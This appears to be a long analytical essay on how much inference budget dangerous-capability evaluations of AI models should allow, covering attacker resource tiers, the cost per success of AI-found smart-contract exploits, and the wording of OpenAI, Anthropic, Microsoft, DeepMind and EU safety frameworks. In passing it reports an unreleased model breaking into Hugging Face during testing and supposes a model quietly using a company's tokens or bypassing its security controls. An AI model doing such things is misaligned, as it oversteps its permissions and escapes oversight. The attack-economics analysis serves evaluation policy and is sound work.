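| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
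| OC1 | 1, with limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 | hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million | well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, in a range of professions | a year | up to $10 million | many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
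| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND drew up these categories, with the help of expert interviews, to work out how well a company must protect its model weights from theft. The budgets are for a whole operation, and none is an estimate of spending on AI. RAND describes the categories as points on a continuum, but they are far apart, and an attacker with $100,000 falls in the hundredfold gap between OC2 and OC3.

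RAND says the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which would cost over $1 billion at the full budget of $10 million each. The national figures RAND collected make this plausible for the richest states. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, enough for 40 to 80 such operations at full budget. But even the richest states would rarely spend $10 million on inference for one task, since that is the entire budget of an OC4 operation.

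RAND's categories cover only hacking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is intended particularly for developers of open-weight models. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang based the five money tiers on what real attackers had spent, adjusted to 2026 dollars.

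| Zhang's tier | Money | Real cases in the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | under $1,000 | stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most about $75 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | attempted bombings of German trains in 2006 and an airliner in 2009 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | campaigns by the Conti ransomware gang |
| Substantial | over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million |

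Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all belong in the two lowest tiers. The tiers reflect what the plots cost, which may be much less than the plotters had. The man who stabbed the MP, for example, used a cheap knife, but he might have spent more if that had helped. The Conti figure also covers a year of running a gang, whereas most of the others cover a single attack. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because there are so few cases.

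Zhang warns that evaluations with trivial budgets may systematically underestimate attackers in the moderate and high tiers. They may underestimate poorer attackers too, because AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and someone with $1,000 could pay for about 100.

### How much of a campaign's budget goes to one task

A gang with $1 million can't spend all of it on inference for one task. It also has to pay people, rent servers and attack more than one target. On average,

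> inference budget per task = campaign budget × share spent on inference ÷ number of tasks

Suppose an OC3 gang spends a fifth of its $1 million on inference and attacks 100 targets, with five tasks per target. It has $200,000 for 500 tasks, or $400 each, but it doesn't have to divide the money equally. If most tasks take only a few dollars and the gang gets stuck on one valuable target, it could spend most of the $200,000 there. A gang that picks the easiest targets will stay near the average, but one that wants to rob a particular bank may go far above it, and a ceiling claim about hard tasks has to allow for that higher spending.

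The share of an attacker's budget spent on inference is hard to estimate. If an OC4 operation has to pay its 100 people out of its $10 million, it has $100,000 per person for the year, which probably leaves little for inference. If the state pays them from another budget, most of the $10 million could go on inference. AI can also free money for inference by reducing the number of hackers needed for each target. ISACA, a professional association for IT security and auditing, describes a campaign in which a Chinese-backed group used Anthropic's Claude for 80–90% of the work in each operation, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points per intrusion.

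A state might also spend far more on finding a software flaw it can reuse than any single operation could justify. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer, at an illustrative cost of $500,000 to buy or develop. If a state uses the flaw in 20 operations, the cost is $25,000 per operation. A state that already has a stock of unused flaws would gain less from another one, however, and RAND points out that an additional attack costs such a state much less than building the capability from scratch.

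The $500,000 is also roughly the most that state would spend on using a model to do the same job. At $50 per attempt, it could buy 10,000 attempts. The model would be cheaper if it succeeded more than once in 10,000 attempts, a rate so low that most tests would record it as zero.

### What a success costs

An attacker who can retry after a failure cares more about the cost per success than the cost per attempt. If each attempt costs $50 and one in 200 succeeds, a success costs $10,000 on average. The attack pays only if the goal is worth more than that plus whatever the attacker spends on staff, equipment and hiding the proceeds. Someone who would gain $3,000 has no financial reason to try, even if they have $1 million to spend.

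Luck matters a good deal to an attacker whose budget covers only one success on average. If the attempts are independent, $10,000 buys 200 of them and a 63% chance of at least one success, so an attacker with only that much could easily lose it all. A 95% chance takes 598 attempts and $29,900. A gang that attacks hundreds of targets can count on paying close to the average cost per success.

A tester who spent $500 on ten attempts at this task would face about a 95% chance that all ten would fail. The tester might then report that the model cannot do the task, even though anyone who stood to gain $50,000 would find the attack profitable.

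Irregular proposed cost per success as a measure of whether hacking with AI makes economic sense. When AISI and Irregular raised the cap on their difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose, as they had expected.

The cheapest cap can be surprisingly low. Suppose a model never succeeds below some budget b₀, and above it the chance of success p rises with the logarithm of the budget:

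> p(b) = k × ln(b/b₀)

If every run uses its full budget, the cost per success is b/p(b). Calculus shows that this is lowest when ln(b/b₀) = 1, which means b is about 2.7 times b₀, whatever the value of k. Take b₀ = $10 and k = 0.05. At the cheapest cap, about $27, a run succeeds 5% of the time and a success costs about $540. At a cap of $1,000, a run succeeds 23% of the time but a success costs about $4,300. (Real runs stop when they succeed, so high caps are somewhat less wasteful than this.)

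AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to measure capability without overspending. That point is a good guide to how a thrifty attacker would divide their money among runs, but it isn't a substitute for the attacker's total budget, since $10,000 would buy 367 runs at $27 each.

An average over many targets can also mislead. "One success in 200" could mean that attacks on every target succeed about once in 200 tries, or that one target in 200 can be breached on the first try and the other 199 can't be breached at all. An attacker who doesn't care which target they rob pays $10,000 either way. For an attacker who wants one particular target, $10,000 is the right estimate in the first case, but in the second the attack will probably fail however much they spend.

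### What AI-found flaws cost and earn

The best evidence on costs and earnings comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one often has an obvious cash value, and researchers can measure that value in a simulation without taking anybody's money.

In a project by Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws, and the resulting exploits took $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476. CryptoRank puts the cost at $1.22 per contract and about $1,738 per flaw, and the average revenue at $1,847 per exploit. That leaves a profit of $109 per exploit, which The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* also reports.

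A profit of 6%, before any expense other than inference, would attract few thieves. The search earned about $1.30 per contract, so even a rich thief looking for profit would have spent no more than that on an average contract. A real attacker used one of the flaws four days after the AI found it and took about $1,000, according to CryptoRank, but finding a flaw cost more than that on average.

But cheaper inference would quickly make these attacks more profitable. Across four generations of Anthropic's models, the tokens needed to build a working exploit fell by 70.2% in under six months. If the cost of GPT-5's search fell by the same proportion, each flaw would cost about $520 to find, and the profit would rise from $109 to about $1,330. Attackers would also have more targets, because a contract that isn't worth checking at $1.22 may be worth checking at 36 cents.

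The sums are much larger for contracts that attackers have already exploited. The models in Anthropic's study developed exploits worth $4.6 million in total for contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. *CyberChainBench* (2026) also tests models on real-world vulnerabilities and gives the cost of each case. The last column below divides cost by score to give a rough cost per success, although the score may not be a simple success rate.

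| Model | Cost per exploit case | Exploit score | Cost divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.37 | 36.6% | about $1 |
| Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | about $11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | about $74 |

The most expensive of the three models had the lowest score. DeepSeek V4 scored nearly as high as Opus 4.7 at a twelfth of the cost, and its exploits stole $44.7 million in simulation. A tester who estimates an attacker's costs from the most expensive model could therefore be wrong by a factor of 70.

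These costs leave out most of the search for a flawed contract. Exploiting a contract known to have a flaw can cost about a dollar, but finding one among thousands of sound contracts with GPT-5 cost $1,738. The studies used different models and contracts, but so large a gap suggests that a thief would spend most of the money checking sound contracts.

*CyberChainBench* also shows how a low cap could hide an ability. The agents often made many calls to the model without earning anything, then took nearly all the available money within a few calls of understanding the flaw. A run that stopped just before that point would have looked like a complete failure.

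*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents. None of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent had scored 61.1% on an existing set of curated tasks. With no successes, there is no cost per success to calculate. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 2.7% would fit the result, so a success would cost at least 37 times as much as an attempt. Profitable exploits could also be impossible for those agents.

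More money might not have helped the agents much, because they often gave up after several failed transactions or didn't understand how the contract interacted with others. Fixing those failures requires better models or better software around them at least as much as a larger budget. The two sets of results also come from different incidents and set-ups, so the $1,738 figure doesn't establish a typical cost for attacks on smart contracts in general.

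Terrorists and states often want something that has no market price, but past spending gives a minimum for what it is worth to them. Aum Shinrikyo put about $69 million into its sarin programme, so the result was evidently worth at least that much to the group. A model that could have replaced a tenth of the programme would have been worth around $7 million to Aum, far more than any ordinary test allows for a task.

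### Open models, resold access and time

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post about attacks that use ready-made software for AI hacking agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, and the resellers sell access to other people's connections.

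Both sources of inference raise two of the three limits. An open model costs less to run, so an attacker can afford more inference, and no developer can cut the attacker off. A reseller can offer a closed model at a discount to someone the developer would refuse to serve. The buyer may lose access when the developer finds the account, but can go to another reseller. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected most groups other than highly capable states to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. For those groups, the public prices of such models are a sensible starting point for a budget.

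Records from AI companies give an incomplete picture of the attackers with the most to spend. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do.

The NCSC's report does not suggest that attackers spend heavily on each target. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also easy to detect. Attackers who can find a forgotten password or an unprotected server within minutes have little reason to spend $10,000 on one victim. They might spend it on a well-defended bank, so the low cost of recent attacks is weak evidence of the most they would pay.

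An agent can use only so much inference per hour, so time also limits spending. When OpenAI's Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, the median costs and times implied a rate of $10 to $11 an hour. At $10 an hour, running an agent nonstop would cost about $1,700 for a week and $88,000 for a year. Spending more in the same time requires a more expensive model, faster service or many agents at once.

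This makes a practical difference to two attackers that Zhang describes. One is a radicalised graduate researcher with less than $1,000 but several months. At $10 an hour, $1,000 would pay for 100 hours of an agent's work, so this person would run out of money long before running out of time. The other is a criminal gang of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, but a week at most. The gang would have to run about 30 agents at once to spend $50,000 on inference in a week, and about 600 to spend $1 million.

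A tester who gives one agent $1 million for a single unbroken run is therefore testing something the gang couldn't do. Dividing the same sum among 600 agents for a week would be closer to a real attack. The result could be quite different, since McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget helps less on tasks with a long sequence of steps. So an attacker's budget per task should include a time limit and a number of parallel runs as well as a sum of money.

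### Companies with ordinary work to do

The deployer's budget matters too, because a model could do harm while working for a law-abiding company, for example by getting around the company's security controls to finish a job. Deployers have legitimate accounts and volume discounts, and they don't have to hide heavy use. They may also have more to gain from a long run than most criminals do.

In a hypothetical case, a software company spends $100,000 on AI agents over 100 days to rewrite a large program. That is 10,000 times the average cost of an AISI run at 50 million tokens, and more than 1,600 times the cost of the most expensive one.

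The $100,000 is the cost of a whole project, so it overstates the budget for one task, as a gang's total budget does. But even one day's spending, $1,000, is 100 times AISI's average for a run. A model that did something its users hadn't asked for wouldn't need the whole budget. One percent of it would pay for 100 average AISI runs, and a company might not notice if 1% of its tokens were used for something else.

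The company could reasonably spend far more. If the same work would take a team of five a year and cost $1 million in wages, the AI bill could rise tenfold before it matched that. AISI also expects more users to be able to afford larger budgets as the price per token falls. One model used a billion tokens on a MirrorCode task that would take an engineer weeks. At the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid for Opus 4.6 on a simulated attack, those tokens would cost about $850, far less than the engineer's wages.

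### Developers that use AI for research

AI companies also worry about models that can do AI research, because such models could speed up the development of still more capable ones. Here the spender is the developer itself, which doesn't pay list price for its own models and can use versions that customers can't buy, as OpenAI did when it tested o3-preview. Its main limit is computing capacity, because chips that run research agents aren't available for training new models or serving customers.

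Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and gives 1% of them to one research problem for 30 days. That comes to 720,000 chip-hours, the same amount that the hypothetical state in the section on units used for its attack. At the Amazon rental price that Wei and colleagues used in their estimate, about $4.50 an hour, those chip-hours would cost more than $3 million. The developer could do this every month for a hundred different problems, but that would take all of its chips.

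A discovery can easily be worth that much. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A method that cut the cost of a $200 million training run by 10% would save $20 million on that run, so a developer could spend several million dollars looking for it and still save money. Savings of this size are not unusual. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a 10% saving is a little over five weeks of progress.

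Research agents may also take longer than hacking agents to learn whether an attempt worked. A hacking agent may find out in seconds, but testing a new training method may occupy hundreds of chips for days, and the experiments could cost more than the agent's own tokens. The experiments are not inference, but the agent can't do the research without them, so the cap on spending has to cover both experiments and tokens. A test that gives the agent unlimited tokens but only one chip for experiments could still badly underestimate what it can do.

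The developer can look up how much computation its own staff already give to research agents, instead of guessing at an outsider's budget. It can take the largest job as a minimum for the cap and add whatever growth it plans before the next test. Testing with all of the developer's computing capacity is impractical because research needs the same chips. But if staff already run $100,000 research jobs on a model, a test capped at $1,000 provides little evidence about what that model can do for the company.

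## What safety frameworks say about the attacker's resources

A developer can look up what its own researchers spend on inference, but for outside attackers it needs a rule for how much testers should allow. Its frontier safety framework is the natural place for that rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have all written about what outsiders could do with a model, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers also covers this. None of them gives an inference budget in tokens, dollars or chip-hours.

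### OpenAI's "high end"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in three areas, biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In general, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI's testers try to approximate the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", meaning the most that the attackers in OpenAI's threat model would be expected to get out of it. They use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software around the model). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they may also train the model further, as an attacker could.

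Testing only for a typical attacker would not meet the "high end" requirement. The word "expected" limits that requirement, so a test need not cover an attacker who spends ten times as much as OpenAI foresaw. The budget should also differ between thresholds, because the threat models differ. The High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, while part of the Critical threshold concerns help for experts, who may have a laboratory and a grant. OpenAI doesn't specify a sum of money for either threshold.

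Choosing the highest-capability settings leaves the budget undecided, because a reasoning setting affects how much a model thinks but not how many steps an agent may take or how many fresh attempts it gets. The highest setting also may not be the most expensive. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its interactive games, maximum effort cost about half as much as medium effort.

OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. That is right, but it leaves out a simpler reason, which is that a larger inference budget can raise the score even when the scaffold and techniques stay the same.

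OpenAI also drops some of this caution when it has to make a decision. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may be dangerous. If a model stays below them, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can thus treat a lower bound on what the model can do as an upper bound. The invented model from the first section solves 18 dangerous tasks at $1,000 each, against a threshold of 25, and a group that saw only that score could clear it. The group can ask for deeper research, such as expert testing, but the framework does not require this when the score was still rising at the budget cap.

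Cost does appear in one place, OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could lead to harm that is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A model that did nothing new but cut the price of a break-in from $5,000 to $50 could therefore qualify. The thresholds themselves don't mention cost. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Read literally, that applies whether the model needs $10 or $10 million for each flaw.

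The framework also lists changes that call for a new assessment of an existing model, including publishing its weights or adding significant new features. The examples do not include a price cut, although one can make a dangerous ability affordable to many more people.

### Which OpenAI rules are in force

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its passage on elicitation repeats the "lower bound" wording but omits the "high end" phrase. OpenAI describes the two documents as complementary, so the "high end" aim in the older one still applies.

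The newer document has two useful provisions. OpenAI applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. When it accepts a model's risks, it also records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A fall in the price of inference is one such condition, so the record could include the inference budget behind a claim that a model cannot do something, and the date when that claim expires.

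In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" its April 2025 framework. It was still using that framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since then, which leaves the April 2025 wording in force.

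In the August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. The announcement includes no figure for how much inference a capability test should use.

One of OpenAI's unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. He didn't blame a small test budget, and the underestimate may have had another cause, but a test that stops too early can also lead a developer to underestimate a model.

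### Anthropic's "realistic attackers"

Anthropic once set a numerical budget for elicitation. The first version of its policy, from 2023, included "using 1% of compute for elicitation", according to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If that meant 1% of training compute, a model that cost $200 million to train would have had a $2 million elicitation budget. That is large compared with the budgets of most tests described so far, but it had to cover every task and every technique. It also depended on the size of the model rather than the attacker's resources, so a model that was cheap to train would have had a small budget even if a rich attacker wanted to use it.

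Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that specific methods go out of date, and adopted the more general aim of matching the efforts of likely adversaries. In a review of the policy's first year, still posted on the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that even while the figure was in force, some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (generating several answers and choosing the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). Both improve results by using more inference. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

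Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the most explicit wording. To release a model without stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from it when given "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Because the policy allowed extrapolation, testers could use fewer resources than an attacker would, as long as they used enough to project what the attacker would achieve. That made the rule practical, but Anthropic did not specify how to make the projection or how far beyond the tested budget it could reach.

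The policy lists scaffolding, further training and expert prompting as examples of what a realistic attacker would have. A tester could provide all three and still stop each run at $100.

Anthropic had to allow for improvements that might become widely accessible after the test. A footnote defines these as techniques that a "moderately resourced group" could use without building a lot of custom infrastructure or having confidential information. Buying $50,000 of ordinary inference requires neither, so the definition doesn't exclude it, but it also doesn't establish that such a group has $50,000.

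Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. A capability curve that is still rising at the cap is a good reason to doubt that the model is far enough below, so a tester following the rule would have had to project the curve, raise the cap or add the safeguards.

A token cap can affect a threshold that doesn't mention money. Under the same version, Anthropic could rule out dangerous ability in AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token cap lengthened one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If the cap has a similar effect on software tasks, a tester using the smaller cap would have placed that model well below Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour range, and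 one using the larger cap would have placed it in the middle.

Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment when a model became notably more capable or when six months of improvements in elicitation methods had accumulated. If the price of a given ability fell 13-fold a year, an attacker's money would buy about 3.6 times as much after six months. In the invented example, that is enough to complete 4 or 5 more tasks.

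### What is left in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the sentence about realistic attackers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the current one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must set out the evidence about what its models can do. Anthropic must put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the policy no longer sets a standard for how hard testers must try to elicit an ability.

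Anthropic's safety framework now comes closer than the others to stating an attacker's budget. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with "millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities.

This budget still covers a whole weapons programme. Suppose a programme has $5 million, spends 5% of it on inference and has 100 hard problems to solve. That leaves $2,500 per problem, at which the invented model would solve about 21 tasks out of 100, below the threshold of 25. If the team got stuck on one problem and spent half of its inference money on it, the budget for that problem would be $125,000, at which the model would solve about 35. The footnote doesn't help a tester choose between these two budgets.

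One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. Here the developer is the one spending, so its staff costs set the budget. If a researcher costs $250 an hour, a model could cost up to $1,250 an hour and still meet the definition. OpenAI's Astra models cost $10 to $11 an hour when they broke into AISI's hardest network. Research may need more inference than hacking does, but a test at that rate would use less than a hundredth of what Anthropic's definition allows. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the $1,250 would include the chips for experiments as well as the model's tokens.

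The other way to reach this threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold this way. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing to investors, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

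As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The decision is also a useful precedent, because Anthropic accepted that it had reached a threshold based on a forecast, without waiting for a model to pass a test. A company could likewise act on what a model will probably do at an inference budget nobody has tried.

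### Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the EU

Microsoft's 2025 framework addresses resources most directly. It says the resources used in elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. Like Anthropic's version 2.2, this lets testers use a smaller budget than the attacker's and project the results. But "available" suggests everything the attacker has, even if the goal would not be worth spending it all.

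*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study that quotes Microsoft's sentence, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One is whether a company justifies its elicitation as thorough enough to match what threat actors would do. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores cover topics from risk tolerance to governance, so they don't measure how well companies handle elicitation. A company might do well on the elicitation criterion without naming a budget, since Microsoft's sentence doesn't contain one.

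Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, testers try to give a model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. Testers must therefore guess what people will build, rather than estimate an attacker's wealth. A system that makes a thousand attempts and chooses the best one is easy to build for anyone who can pay for it.

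The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes furthest on inference. Companies that sign it agree to match the relevant misuse actors' ability to elicit a model's capabilities, and the code lists adjusting test-time compute as one way to avoid underestimating those capabilities. They also agree to give their testers enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, so a signatory that tested only short, single runs would struggle to defend its results. But the code doesn't specify how much computation is enough, and a regulator who thought $1,000 per task was too little would have to argue that from the threat model.

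GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, which makes vague wording in them matter more. A company that chooses a low cap on inference under its own voluntary policy risks criticism, but under a law the same choice could determine whether it has complied.

### Three wordings applied to one model

The invented model and extortion gang from the previous section show how much readings of the same wording can differ. The gang has $500,000 and would gain $50,000 from succeeding at a task. Suppose most gangs of this kind would spend only about $2,000 on a single task. The table gives a lenient and a strict reading of three companies' wording, and how many of 100 dangerous tasks the model would solve under each reading.

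| Wording | Lenient reading | Result | Strict reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "high end of expected elicitation" | One run at the highest setting, costing $100 | 10 solved, below 25 | The most such a gang would rationally spend, $50,000 | 32 solved, reached |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: "realistic attackers" | A test capped at $1,000, projected to the usual $2,000 | 20 solved, below 25 | The same test, projected to $50,000 | 32 solved, reached |
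| Microsoft: resources "available to actors" | The gang's money spread over 100 tasks, $5,000 each | 24 solved, below 25 | All of the gang's money on one task, $500,000 | 40 solved, reached |

The budgets run from $100 to $500,000, and each wording allows either verdict. OpenAI's stated aim of approximating an adversary's full ability counts strongly against the $100 run, even though such a run could satisfy every measure on OpenAI's list. It is also unreasonable to assume that the gang would spend all its money on a goal worth a tenth of that. But the readings from $2,000 to $50,000 are all defensible, and the verdict changes within that range, at about $7,500.

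The wordings also imply different testing costs. Anthropic's testers would spend at most $100,000 on the 100 tasks under either reading, because they could stop at $1,000 per task and project the rest. The EU code's language about matching misuse actors doesn't mention projection, so a company that took it literally and tested at $50,000 per task could spend up to $5 million. However, the cheaper method depends on an accurate projection. The second hypothetical model in the first section also solves 18 tasks at $1,000 but never solves any more, so the same projection would wrongly put it at 32.

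A company could remove most of this ambiguity with one sentence in its framework, such as "We test for criminal groups that would spend up to $50,000 on one task." People could then argue about whether $50,000 is the right limit, which would be more useful than arguing about what "realistic" means.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

The gap in the frameworks caused a public dispute when Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more inference compute than Gemini 3 Pro. In ARC Prize's tests on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and a preview of Deep Think scored 45% at about $77. The score rose 14 points for about 95 times the cost, or roughly 7 points for each tenfold increase in cost.

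Google did not publish a separate model card (similar to a system card) for Deep Think. Critics objected that the company had released a more capable system without publishing safety results for it. Brown, who works at OpenAI, replied that outsiders could probably have built the same system by paying for more inference on the model already on sale.

If Brown is right, people could have reached Deep Think's level of ability from the day Google released the underlying model, so that model's card should already have covered it, and a separate card would have come too late. If Google had published results for Gemini 3 Pro at budgets up to Deep Think's, it would have had a good case for not writing another card. Without such results, Brown's reply extends the problem to every model whose developer tests it at a low cap and then sells unlimited inference.

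Brown says only "probably", so the critics may be partly right. An outsider may not know how Google divides the inference among attempts or how it chooses the final answer, and McFadyen and colleagues found that such choices can change results substantially. A ready-made mode also helps people who could not have built one. So Google had some reason to test Deep Think itself, even if a well-funded group could have come close to it without Google's help. OpenAI's framework would also support such a test, since it calls for a new assessment when a company adds significant new features to an existing model.

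### What companies publish with their results

A company can publish its test budgets even if its framework doesn't require it to. Many companies don't, which is partly why McFadyen and colleagues had trouble finding out what budgets are usual.

Some results come with a number of attempts instead. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. That is more informative than a percentage alone, but a reader also needs to know how long each attempt could be. Anthropic was more precise about BrowseComp, a commercial benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. Its launch notes for the same model gave a limit of 10 million tokens and explained how the software shortened the model's history along the way. Anthropic evidently can report such details, but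 it gave fewer of them for the hacking result, which is the one that bears on safety.

Claims about what a model cannot do tend to come with even less information about the inference budget. On its policy page, Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Anthropic is candid in both statements, but neither includes a budget. For covert capabilities, the relevant budget would be what Anthropic's own staff let a model use, since the concern is what the model might do during its ordinary work.

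OpenAI's August announcement about Astra has a similar gap. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned that it had assessed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical for cybersecurity. Rating Sol below Critical puts a ceiling on what it can do, but OpenAI did not state an inference budget for that claim in the announcement. AISI, by contrast, had described its own results as a floor on what Sol can do.

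Leaving out the budget matters less when a test finds that a model has a capability. OpenAI concluded that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", and a larger budget would not overturn that. But the cost still determines which attackers we should worry about, and OpenAI's statement is compatible with a low or a high cost. AISI's median cost for GPT-6 Astra to break into a simulated network was $429, which a hobbyist could afford, whereas only states could have afforded the attack at $10 million.

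A company could improve on this without publishing a full capability curve. For the invented model, it could report 16 tasks solved at $500 and 18 at $1,000. Readers would see that the last doubling of the budget still added 2 tasks, and that a threshold of 25 might not be far off. If the testers logged the cost of each success, they already have both numbers, so reporting them would take almost no extra work.

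Reviewers could also ask for the inference budget used in testing. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must judge whether the full report contains enough information to assess the risks. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing for major releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. If a safety case claims that a model cannot do something, a reviewer could reasonably send it back until the company adds the budget.

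## Reasoning about budgets that nobody has tested

Supporting a claim that a model can't do things like break into a bank costs more than an attacker would spend trying to break into one, because the evaluator has to pay for many tasks, and for several runs at each, since a single failure may be bad luck. At $10,000 a run, 100 tasks with five runs each cost up to $5 million, 500 times the cost of an attacker's single run. Runs that succeed stop early and cost less, but a claim that a model can't do something depends mostly on failed runs, which can use up their whole budget.

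Evaluators will therefore often have to make claims about budgets they haven't tested.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting only days with a new model before its release, rather than the weeks they used to get. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage caps. More money wouldn't fix this, because a single agent would need about six weeks to spend $10,000 at the $10 an hour that OpenAI's Astra models cost on AISI's hardest network.

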